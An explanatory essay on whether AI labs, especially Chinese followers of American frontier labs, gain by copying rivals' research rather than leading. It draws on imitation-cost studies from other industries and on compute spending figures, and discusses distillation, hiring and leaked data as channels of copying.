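# Fast-follower strategy in frontier AI: the economics of copying a rival's research

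## The case for following instead of leading

A fast follower is a company or country that lets a rival make a discovery first and then copies it quickly. Frontier research in artificial intelligence (AI) costs billions of dollars a year, and much of what a company learns from it spreads to other companies. A country that is behind could try to match the leader's research, or it could wait, copy the results, and spend the money it saves on something else. The main example is the United States and China. American companies build the strongest models, and Chinese companies are their closest foreign competitors.

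### What frontier research consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. To build one, a company needs data and compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. It also needs to know how to use them, and most of the research money goes into finding out. Researchers run experiments at various scales to see which designs and training methods work. They use existing models to generate synthetic training data, and they train whole models that are never released. The final training run then produces the model that is released. That model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can run it. Running the model for customers, called inference, takes a great deal more compute.

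Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs for its released models. Most of the rest went toward working out what to build. MiniMax and Z.ai, two far smaller Chinese developers, also spent less than a quarter of their research compute on final runs. Inference is a separate cost of similar size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's inputs, estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving its products. These costs keep growing. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

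The leader is the country or laboratory at the frontier, and the follower is the one behind it that can copy from it. In late 2026 the leading laboratories are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. The main followers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of China's leading models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap in compute is larger. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a White House report that puts the United States' share of the world's compute at 74%.

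"Months behind" can refer to either the lag, which is how many months ago the leader had the follower's current capability, or the catch-up time, which is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why the two differ. The follower in Gan's model advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever reaches it from the leader. Diffusion falls toward zero as the follower closes in, because less remains to copy. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

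### How the knowledge gets out

Leakage is any flow of knowledge from the leader to the follower, lawful or not, that the leader isn't paid for. Economists call the benefit to the recipient a spillover. Leakage happens through four channels.

Followers most commonly learn from a leader's research through published or observed results. They can read the leader's papers, study a released model's behaviour to infer how it was built, or learn that something is possible and direct their own efforts there. Unreleased work stays hidden for longer, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of rival AI firms, assumes that internal capabilities become observable only after a delay.

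People also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Microsoft staffed a new research team partly with people it had hired from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Knowledge also moves between countries this way. TechCentral's *China is closing in on US tech lead despite constraints* (2026) names Yao Shunyu, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, among the leading figures in Chinese AI.

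Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used them to build 10,750 bilingual examples for further training one of Alibaba's models, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Commercial distillation is allegedly done on a far larger scale. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese firms, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a Washington think tank.

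A follower's remaining option is to steal trade secrets or the model weights themselves. In 2024 American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer over AI trade secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could skip the research and training, and would need only enough compute to run the model.

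Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers all over the world use it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, and American officials warned Chinese regulators in July 2026 that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique. Distillers usually pay for access to the model, but at prices the seller set with ordinary users in mind, and they can use the answers to build a competing product.

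### The argument in five premises

Microsoft has made the plainest public statement of a fast-follower strategy in AI. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI, told CNBC that there were advantages in building models "three or six months behind" the best (*Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*, NBC San Diego). He said that waiting for others to go first made it cheaper to build for a specific use, while being first was very expensive and duplicated work unnecessarily. Microsoft's strategy, he said, was "to really play a very tight second".

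For a country, the same reasoning rests on five premises.

1. Copying costs much less than inventing. The usual measure is the imitation cost ratio: what it costs to copy an innovation divided by what it cost to make it first. In AI the reasoning starts from the breakdown of research spending above. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival who can learn that from the leader might skip much of the bill.
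2. A follower can use what leaks with little research of its own. Absorptive capacity is the ability to understand and use outside knowledge, and organisations build it up by doing research themselves. The premise is that a little of that research goes a long way.
3. Leaks come reliably enough to keep the follower close. One lucky leak is not a strategy. The follower has to be able to count on next year's discoveries getting out about as fast as this year's did.
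4. Close second is worth nearly as much as first. Economists speak of a second-mover advantage when arriving second leaves a party better off than arriving first. The premise is weaker than that: second place may be worse, as long as it is only a little worse.
5. A leader that expects rivals to copy it gains less from spending, and cuts back. The relevant quantity is appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that the innovator manages to keep.

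Premises 1 to 4 together yield a piece of advice: the follower should spend less than it would if nothing leaked. The arithmetic behind the advice is short. Suppose that inventing costs *C* and copying costs *rC*, where *r* is the imitation cost ratio, with the follower's own supporting research counted in. Let *V₁* be the value of coming first and *V₂* the value of coming a close second. Even if paying *C* made first place certain, following would be the better deal whenever

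(1 − *r*)*C* > *V₁* − *V₂*

or in words, whenever copying saves more than first place adds. If inventing costs 100 and copying costs 30, the follower should follow unless first place is worth at least 70 more than second. In practice no budget makes first place certain. If the full price buys only a probability *p* of coming first, and a close second otherwise, then the right-hand side shrinks to *p*(*V₁* − *V₂*) and following looks better still.

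Premises 1 and 2 both affect *r*. Premise 3 affects *V₂*, because a follower that stops getting leaks does not stay a close second for long. So cheap copying alone does not justify following, since a company that could copy at a tenth of the price would still be right to race if first place were worth enough.

With premise 5 added, the conclusion is that both sides race less. The follower spends less because it can copy, and the leader spends less because copying reduces its return. In the extreme case, called a waiting game, both delay because each prefers that the other pay for the discovery. People who worry about an AI race would like this second conclusion to be true, which is a reason to be careful with it.

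Premises 1, 2 and 3 are factual, and someone with access to enough company accounts, training records and release dates could in principle settle them. Premise 4 is about what the follower wants and premise 5 is about what the leader wants, and facts can only partly settle those.

The case for following depends partly on how much second place is worth. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the race has no finish line, and predicts that competitors will replicate even artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks). If so, a follower can tolerate a delay of a few months. But a government that thinks the first country to reach some threshold gains a lasting military advantage will reject this argument for following, however cheap copying is.

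The leader's side has the same mixture. For a company, *V₁* depends partly on sales, which can be measured. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), newer rival models account for about four fifths of the market share that a frontier model loses to other products in its first year. Those rivals include other leaders, so the figure does not measure losses to copying. How the leader responds to such losses depends on its goal. A company that wants profit might cut back, or it might speed up its work to have something new to sell. A government that wants security may care little about the lost revenue.

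### Choosing to follow and having no choice

The argument for following applies to companies and countries that could choose to lead. Others follow because they lack chips or money. The two groups are hard to tell apart from the outside, because both spend less than the leader and copy what they can.

Microsoft's case shows how easily a contractual constraint can be mistaken for a strategic choice. When Suleyman was recommending a tight second, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. Goldman and Kahn reported in November 2025 that the restrictions were gone and that Suleyman had announced a team meant to develop "the absolute frontier". Semafor later reported that the company was hurrying to catch up with the leading laboratories and that Suleyman refused to let it distil from other companies' models.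 The cost argument may well have been sincere, but Microsoft dropped the strategy soon after it became free to do so, which suggests the contract was a large part of why it had followed.

The evidence is mixed on whether China is following by choice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* calls the country's approach "partly driven by necessity", since American export controls on advanced chips and tighter finances make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American ones on compute. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, which suggests they are not content with second place, and TechCentral reported in January 2026 that leading Chinese researchers thought the lack of advanced chip-making tools was holding back the whole sector. But government policy also plays a part. Beijing directs state support towards using AI in factories, hospitals and schools. And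 when Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips, Beijing limited imports of it to favour domestic chipmakers. Beijing chose to give up some compute to build its own chip industry, but it may want that industry because it means to lead in AI later.

Copying alone doesn't show whether a laboratory chose to follow or lacked the chips to lead. A laboratory short of chips would distil, and so would one that accepted the five premises. In September 2026 three American security agencies described distillation as "the core" of Chinese companies' development strategy, in an advisory that CyberScoop covered. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query many times. China also has no single decision-maker, and a ministry might be happy with a strategy that the companies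 under it resent. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller* that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has warned that the country may suffer for its use of distillation.

Better evidence would come from what a follower does when it can get more chips or money. If it uses them for its own frontier experiments, it was probably following because it had to. If it doesn't buy the chips, or uses them to serve customers while it goes on copying, following looks like a choice, unless it has another reason to refuse them, as Beijing did with the H200. Internal plans from before the American chip controls would also help, if they already aimed for second place. So would what the follower does after catching up, since one that prefers second place has no reason to fund the next advance alone.

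The difference matters for policy because extra chips speed up a follower that lacks them but do much less for one that has decided not to race. Stopping leaks sets back a follower that can't replace the leaked research, but it could push one with money to spare to fund research it had been getting almost free.

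## What copying costs in other industries

The first premise is that copying costs much less than inventing. Economists began to measure the difference around 1980, in companies that made chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Their main measure, the imitation cost ratio, is the copier's cost divided by the innovator's. A matching ratio compares the time each took.

### The first measurements

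In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) collected data on the cost of copying 48 new products, chosen more or less at random from recent launches by major firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, so those figures came from experience. Nobody had yet copied the other 14, so the innovating firms estimated what a copy would cost. The economists thought these estimates were reliable, but an innovator may overrate its own head start, so the estimates deserve less trust than the other figures.

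They included in the cost of a copy applied research, product specifications, a prototype or pilot plant, factory and equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. If the innovator held a patent, they also included the cost of inventing around it. They considered only legal copying. They measured the time to copy from the start of the copier's applied research, if it did any, to the day its product went on sale.

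In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield later put the average cost ratio at about 0.65 and the average time ratio at about 0.70. For about half of the products, the cost ratio was below 0.40 or above 0.90, so a copier that budgeted for the average would often have badly misjudged its costs.

For about one product in seven, the copy cost at least as much as the original, though it was no better. In many of these cases, the innovator knew more about the field from years of making related products, and rivals could not get that knowledge from its patents. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, traced much of the variation among products to three factors: the share of the innovator's costs spent on research, whether the product was a drug under federal regulation, and whether it was a new use for a material that another firm had patented.

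Patents usually added little to the cost of copying. The firms estimated that a patent had raised it by 11% for the median patented product. The median was about 30% for drugs, 10% for chemicals and 7% for electronics and machinery. But six of the 33 products for which Mansfield gives estimates would cost at least twice as much to copy with a patent as without one. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the firm would have had to publish what it was keeping secret.

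Patents didn't keep rivals out for long either. Within four years of launch, competitors had copied 60% of the successful patented products. For about half of the innovations, the firms thought patents had delayed rivals by less than a few months, though for about 15% they estimated the delay at four years or more.

An average saving of about a third gives the first premise only modest support. The premise is clearly true of the products that cost least to copy, but false for one product in seven. A would-be follower therefore needs to know which kind of product it plans to copy.

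### Major innovations cost more to copy

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed a much wider range of industries, with answers from 650 research managers in 130 American lines of business. The managers estimated the cost of duplicating a competitor's innovation as a percentage of what the competitor had spent on research and development (R&D). These percentages are hard to compare directly with Mansfield's because his costs also include factories and marketing.

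The survey separated major innovations from typical ones, and patented innovations from unpatented ones. *Innovation versus Imitation* (Harabi, 1991) made the same distinctions in a survey of 358 Swiss firms. The table sorts 127 American lines of business by their managers' median answer for new products. The last column gives the Swiss median for products and manufacturing processes combined.

| Innovation | 50% or less | 51–75% | 76–100% | Over 100%, or no timely copy possible | Swiss median |
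|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 5 | 17 | 63 | 42 | 80% |
| Major, unpatented | 18 | 58 | 40 | 11 | 50% |
| Typical, patented | 20 | 64 | 32 | 11 | 70% |
| Typical, unpatented | 67 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 40% |

In 67 of the 127 lines, managers put the cost of copying a typical unpatented product at half the innovator's R&D cost or less. Major innovations cost more to copy, and in a third of the lines managers thought that a copy of a major patented product would either cost more than the original or come too late to matter. A country that wants to stay close to the AI frontier has to copy the leader's major advances, so the top two rows are the better guide. They suggest that, without patents, copying costs between half and three quarters as much as the original R&D.

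Copying a major innovation also takes longer than copying a typical one. The median American respondent said one to three years for a major new product and six months to a year for a typical unpatented one. Harabi's Swiss medians for unpatented innovations were 16 months for major ones and 10 months for typical ones.

All these figures are managers' opinions. Managers in the same industry often disagreed, and their answers about costs varied so much that Levin and colleagues could not establish clear differences between industries. The contrast between major and typical innovations is better supported, because it appears in both countries and for both products and processes.

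The estimates also apply only to firms that can make a copy. In most American lines of business, managers thought that no more than five firms could duplicate a major new product. The Swiss median was three. The second premise covers what it takes to become one of those firms.

Levin and colleagues also asked managers to rate, from 1 to 7, how well different methods protect an innovator's advantage. For new products, managers gave patents 4.3 and secrecy 3.6. They gave lead time (the head start itself) 5.4 and moving quickly down the learning curve (getting better at making something, and making it at lower cost, as the firm makes more of it) 5.1. Good sales and service scored highest, at 5.6. For new manufacturing processes, lead time and learning again scored much higher than patents.

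In a comment printed with the survey, Zvi Griliches doubted that a score of five meant the same thing to different managers. That is a fair objection to comparing small differences in scores, but the gap between the scores for lead time and patents is large and remains under several ways of averaging the answers.

The managers' estimates of copying cost were almost uncorrelated with how highly they rated lead time and learning. In the earlier inequality, then, we can infer little from a low *r* about the gap between *V₁* and *V₂*.

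### What a copier still has to pay for

People who expect copying to be almost free tend to think of an innovation as an idea, and ideas are cheap to repeat. But most of the cost of a new manufactured product comes after the idea. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, broke down the cost of new products at 50 American firms and 50 similar Japanese ones:

| Stage | United States | Japan |
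|---|---|---|
| Applied research | 18% | 14% |
| Product specifications | 8% | 7% |
| Prototype or pilot plant | 17% | 16% |
| Tooling, equipment and factories | 23% | 44% |
| Manufacturing start-up | 17% | 10% |
| Marketing start-up | 17% | 8% |

If a copier got the research and specifications for free but spent as much as the innovator on everything else, it would still pay 74% of the original cost based on the American figures, and about 79% based on the Japanese figures. To get down to 65%, it would also have to save on the later stages, perhaps by building fewer prototypes.

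The older ratios of imitation cost to innovation cost may not apply to AI, mainly because working out what to build takes up most of the research compute. A copier that can skip that work might save a larger share of the original cost than a copier of machine tools could.

The copier also has to acquire know-how that nobody has written down. An experienced firm's engineers know from habit which settings work and which faults to expect. Even a company that wants to pass on its methods has to spend money to do it. *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (Teece, 1977) measured the resources that firms used to move a manufacturing technology from a plant in one country to a plant in another. A copier usually has to manage without the original engineers' help, unless it can hire some of them.

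Much of the missing knowledge has to come from the copier's own experiments. When Levin and colleagues asked managers how firms learn about a rival's new products, independent R&D scored highest, at 5.0. Taking the product apart to see how it works scored 4.8, and hiring the rival's researchers scored 4.1. Studying the original may not help much if the product is complicated. Managers reported very high copying costs for guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery, with or without patents. Levin and colleagues attributed this to how hard such complex products are to reverse engineer.

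The copier then has to test its version by building and running a prototype or pilot plant, because a design that works in the innovator's factory may fail in one with different equipment and suppliers.

How much a copier saves also depends on how good it is at copying. In a separate sample of 30 American and 30 Japanese firms, Mansfield compared new products based on outside technology, many of them imitations, with products based on the firms' own technology. Japanese firms spent about 50% less on the products that used outside technology and finished them about 25% sooner. American firms saved almost nothing overall. They developed these products faster and for less money, but they took longer to bring them to market and spent about as much doing so as they did for products based on their own technology.

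Mansfield's explanation is that the two groups copied differently. The Japanese firms were more likely to change the product's design and cut its production cost substantially. The American firms put more money into marketing, to position products that resembled others already on sale. The same outside technology was therefore worth a great deal to the Japanese firms and little to the American ones, which is a reason to be wary of quoting a single imitation cost ratio for a whole technology.

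### Projects that fail

If an innovation cost the leader 100, a copier pays 40 at a cost ratio of 0.4 and saves 60. The saving falls to 35 at a ratio of 0.65 and to 10 at 0.9. By the earlier inequality, racing is worthwhile only if first place is worth more than second by at least the amount copying would save.

But the leader's 100 covers only the product that reached the market. The leader also paid for projects it abandoned, which a copier can skip by waiting to see what works. The business book *Managing Imitation Strategies* counts this among the imitator's main advantages, since the imitator can avoid costly mistakes such as chasing a market that turns out not to exist. An imitation cost ratio leaves this saving out because it compares the cost of a finished product only with the cost of its copy.

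The correction is simple if the spending on failures is known. Let *f* be what the leader spends on failed projects for every unit it spends on successful ones. The true cost of inventing is then (1 + *f*)*C*, and the ratio that matters to a follower is

*r* / (1 + *f*)

With an invented figure of 50 spent on failures for every 100 spent on a success, *f* is 0.5, and the example changes considerably:

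| Measured ratio | Copier pays | Saving on the product alone | Saving with failures counted | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40 | 60 | 110 | 0.27 |
| 0.65 | 65 | 35 | 85 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 0.60 |

Even the copier with the worst ratio now saves more than half of what the leader spent on the successful product. In a field where most attempts fail, *f* could be well above 1, so copying could be cheap overall even if each copy were expensive.

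But copiers also fail, and the surveys probably miss those failures too. Richard Gilbert, another economist who commented on the survey by Levin and colleagues, pointed out that the sample could not include firms that had tried to compete and gone out of business. Mansfield's 34 actual copies likewise had to reach the market to be counted. If the copier in the middle row also spent 20 on failed attempts, its corrected ratio would rise from 0.43 to 0.57.

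Leaving out the leader's failures and leaving out the copier's failures skew the cost comparison in opposite directions, and it is hard to say in general which effect is larger. The leader's failures probably matter more when nobody knows what will work, because the leader then has to try many approaches. If everyone can see what works but few can build it, the copier's failures matter more.

### Why copying faster costs more

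A copier can't start until it knows there is something to copy. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how soon rivals learned of their work. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

Knowledge can spread between countries at a similar pace. Segerstrom, an economist who models innovation and imitation, cites John Tilton's 1971 study of semiconductors, then a new technology. On average, Japanese firms began commercial production one year after an American firm made the initial discovery.

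A copier can finish sooner by spending more. It can try several designs at once in case some fail, or order factory equipment before the design is final and accept that some of it will be wrong. It can also start before the leader's details have leaked, but then it has to pay for research that would have been unnecessary a year later. Levin and colleagues knew of evidence for this trade-off between cost and time, so they asked managers what it would take to make a copy that had "a significant impact on the market". They wanted to avoid estimates for slow copies that would arrive too late to sell.

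A company can copy a given product sooner by spending more. This is consistent with the pattern across Mansfield's 48 products, where the ones that were expensive to copy also tended to be slow to copy, because harder products take both more money and more time.

Starting before the leader's launch shortens the copier's delay, but it also gives up some of the saving on failed projects. If a leader takes 36 months to bring a product to market and decides after six months to develop it, rivals that hear of the decision a year later can start copying in month 18. At Mansfield's average time ratio of 0.70, a copy takes about 25 months. A copier that starts in month 18 finishes in month 43, seven months behind the leader, while one that waits for the launch finishes in month 61, about two years behind.

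In month 18, however, the copier can't tell which of the leader's projects will succeed. Suppose again that the leader spends 50 on failures for every 100 on a success, and that every copy costs 65% of the original. The patient copier copies only the successful product and pays 65. An early copier that copies every project to completion pays 65% of 150, or 97.5. It could pay less by dropping projects when it learned that the leader had dropped them, but that news also takes time to leak. These figures also assume that the early copier works as cheaply as the patient one, which is generous because the early copier has less information to work from.

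Giachetti and Balzano (2026) argue that this kind of risk slows copying. They expect firms to copy more slowly while a technology is in transition and nobody knows which innovations will last than after the industry has settled on a dominant design. A fast follower that means to stay only months behind can't wait for a dominant design, so it should expect to spend money copying some of the leader's mistakes.

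## What a follower in frontier AI saves and what it still pays for

Mansfield's average ratio of 0.65 comes from products that needed factories and tooling. AI laboratories spend most of their money on compute, so testing the first premise on AI requires a breakdown of their spending. Epoch AI compiled the 2025 accounts of three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The figures are in millions of dollars.

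| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, nine months | Z.ai, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Anthropic column is the least certain because it rests on the company's own projections from late in the year. The company's costs have also grown since then. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that still went to research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the share for serving customers at less than a third.

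### What each kind of leak takes off the bill

Different leaks save a follower different things:

| Item | Published or observed results | People who change jobs | Distillation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Fewer, because the follower knows what worked | Fewer still, because recruits know the settings | Little saved | None needed for this model |
| Failed runs | Some avoided | More avoided, because recruits know what failed | Little saved | None needed for this model |
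| Final training run | Better methods, same kind of run | Fewer mistakes | Less compute for some skills | None needed for this model |
| Data and training environments | A better idea of what to collect | Knowledge of recipes and suppliers | Replaces part of the data | None needed for this model |
| Staff | A smaller research team | Costs money, since recruits want good pay | Less work for people who write and label examples | A small team to run and adapt the model |
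| Serving users | More efficient methods | More efficient methods | Cheaper if the copy is smaller | Nothing saved |

Experiments are the largest item. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. So for every dollar that went on final runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research compute, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. A follower that learns from the leader ought to need fewer experiments per final run, and MiniMax fits that expectation. But a single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training compute. Leave out the Hailuo models and MiniMax's final runs fall to about 12% of its research compute, much like Z.ai's. (That is a lower bound, because the experiments behind Hailuo are still in the total.)

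These percentages don't show how much smaller the followers' budgets are. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final runs. MiniMax spent roughly $110 million on the same item over a year, and Z.ai spent $190 million. Both companies could have skipped most of the leader's experiments and still spent most of a small budget on experiments of their own. We can't tell from the accounts how much of the difference comes from copying and how much from lacking the money or chips to do more.

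No laboratory publishes what it spends on failures. In Epoch AI's breakdown, the 90% of OpenAI's research compute outside the final runs includes both dead ends and trial runs that prepare for a successful model. So for OpenAI's compute, *f* (the spending on failures for every unit spent on successes) can't be much above nine, and is probably far lower. A released model shows a follower which approach the leader kept, but much less about the approaches it dropped. To learn about those, the follower needs to hire someone who worked there at the time.

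The costs a follower might avoid seem to be growing. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for its new flagship model was smaller than the one before.

A follower can also get some of a leader's data from the supplier that sold it. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, published in the newsletter AI Proem, collects off-the-record accounts from Beijing. In one of them, a frontier laboratory pays a supplier around $10 million for a set of expertly labelled examples, which the supplier may not resell for one or two months. Chinese laboratories then buy part of the same set for $1–2 million. These accounts are anecdotal, and the discount is smaller than it looks because the later buyers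 get only part of the set. Still, the resale delay is a plausible reason a follower could end up a fixed number of months behind, regardless of the quality of its researchers.

The same people told AI Proem that some Chinese laboratories also save on the base model, by waiting for DeepSeek to release one openly and doing only the later stages of training themselves. If so, one follower pays for a base model that several others use. But the newsletter also cites public documents that describe a good deal of further training. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for instance, was trained on about 15 trillion more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) after its base model was finished.

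Staff cost less in China, but a Chinese laboratory would have that advantage whether it was inventing or copying. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Copying reduces the number of people a laboratory needs, but nobody has good figures for how much.

Serving users costs a follower as much per answer as it costs the leader, unless the follower's model is smaller or its methods are better. A thief who got Anthropic's weights for nothing would still have needed the $2.7 billion that Anthropic spent on serving users in 2025, 28% of its total costs, to serve the same number of people. The thief could train the stolen model further or use it to generate as much synthetic data as its chips allowed, and both would help with the next model. But without a research programme,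 the thief would still have to run experiments, or get the results of other laboratories' experiments, to learn how to build something better.

### Making up for a tenfold gap in compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways a lab with so much less compute could stay competitive: finding better methods faster than the leaders do, replicating the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute much more than the lab with more. A method that makes everyone's training three times as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

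Epoch AI doubts that labs short of compute will find better methods faster. Scarcity pushes them to be efficient, and they risk less on an unusual idea than a company whose training runs are many times larger. DeepSeek has produced several well-regarded methods this way. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some of the best ideas save more in larger training runs. Richer labs can also pay for the best researchers. Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of compute, developed the modern language model and the reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers).

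Replication has a better record. The essay's older example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew AlphaFold 2's general design, but not the details of its architecture or training, built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of how closely a prediction matches the real protein, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. RoseTTAFold took roughly 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, about half of the 3 × 10²¹ used for AlphaFold 2, but it was clearly worse, and Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient of the two overall. The example is good evidence that a few public hints can save a lot of time, but weak evidence that they save compute.

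DeepSeek-R1 appears to show a much larger saving, but the estimate is uncertain and incomplete. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 the following January. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and makes what it calls a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, which would be a tenfold saving. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the extra training for reasoning took relatively little compute. Nobody outside OpenAI can check either assumption. The comparison also leaves out both companies' experiments, which for a typical laboratory cost several times as much as the final run, so it doesn't show that R1 cost a tenth as much as o1 to develop.

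Just knowing that something is possible may be very valuable. Epoch AI had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after the announcement. But Anthropic is not short of compute, and the rumour illustrates that spillovers also reach the leaders, which is a problem for followers. American laboratories can read DeepSeek's papers and download its models, and researchers move in both directions.

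Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need to train a model, which might take three months, while the leader kept working. Epoch AI adds that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so leaks evidently haven't removed the need for experiments. That is true, but for the reason given above it doesn't rule out a large saving. Studies of spillovers in other industries also support Epoch AI's doubts. In one that it cites, a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%, which is a real benefit but would hardly make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

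### What distillation saves

Epoch AI thinks that distillation, or training on the leaders' models, is the most promising of the three, but the direct evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek used R1 to train some of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, they reached scores in competition mathematics that would otherwise have taken at least a hundred times as much initial training compute. For graduate-level science questions, the saving was only severalfold. Quoting either figure as the value of distillation in general is risky because the saving varied so much between the two tests.

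Broader comparisons give smaller figures. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation contributed at most a factor of six. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its own larger ones. The mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters (individual weights), yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse, however, on questions that depend on knowing many facts.

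A copy also loses ability if it is made too small. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The distilled Qwen models scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, and 28.9% with 1.5 billion.

From this evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. A follower that wanted only one narrow skill could save more. This seems about right, although the evidence mixes savings in data with savings in model size, and it is unclear how either converts into compute.

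American laboratories describe a much larger threat. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its later count, across four firms, was much higher. Anthropic said that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them independently.

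Nathan Lambert, who works on open models in the United States, replied in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the numbers supported a more mixed conclusion. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably the work of a small team and would make a negligible difference to its next model. But at 10,000–25,000 tokens an exchange, the volumes for MiniMax and Moonshot would come to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of training meaningfully. For comparison, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of example.

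But Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial even for them. Using another model's answers well is itself a research problem, and a stronger model's answers sometimes make the model trained on them worse. More importantly, the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Most of the compute goes on producing the attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them because the model has to produce them itself. So the follower still has to build or buy the tasks and pay for the chips its own model needs to attempt them.

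Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, makes a related point about DeepSeek, which had by far the fewest alleged exchanges yet was among China's strongest developers. If distillation kept Chinese models close, we might expect the heaviest user to be the strongest. But this argument is limited because Anthropic could count only exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had earlier accused DeepSeek of taking hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, and nobody has published a total across all American providers. Sokhansanj reasonably concludes that nobody knows how much distillation contributes and that the American government should test it.

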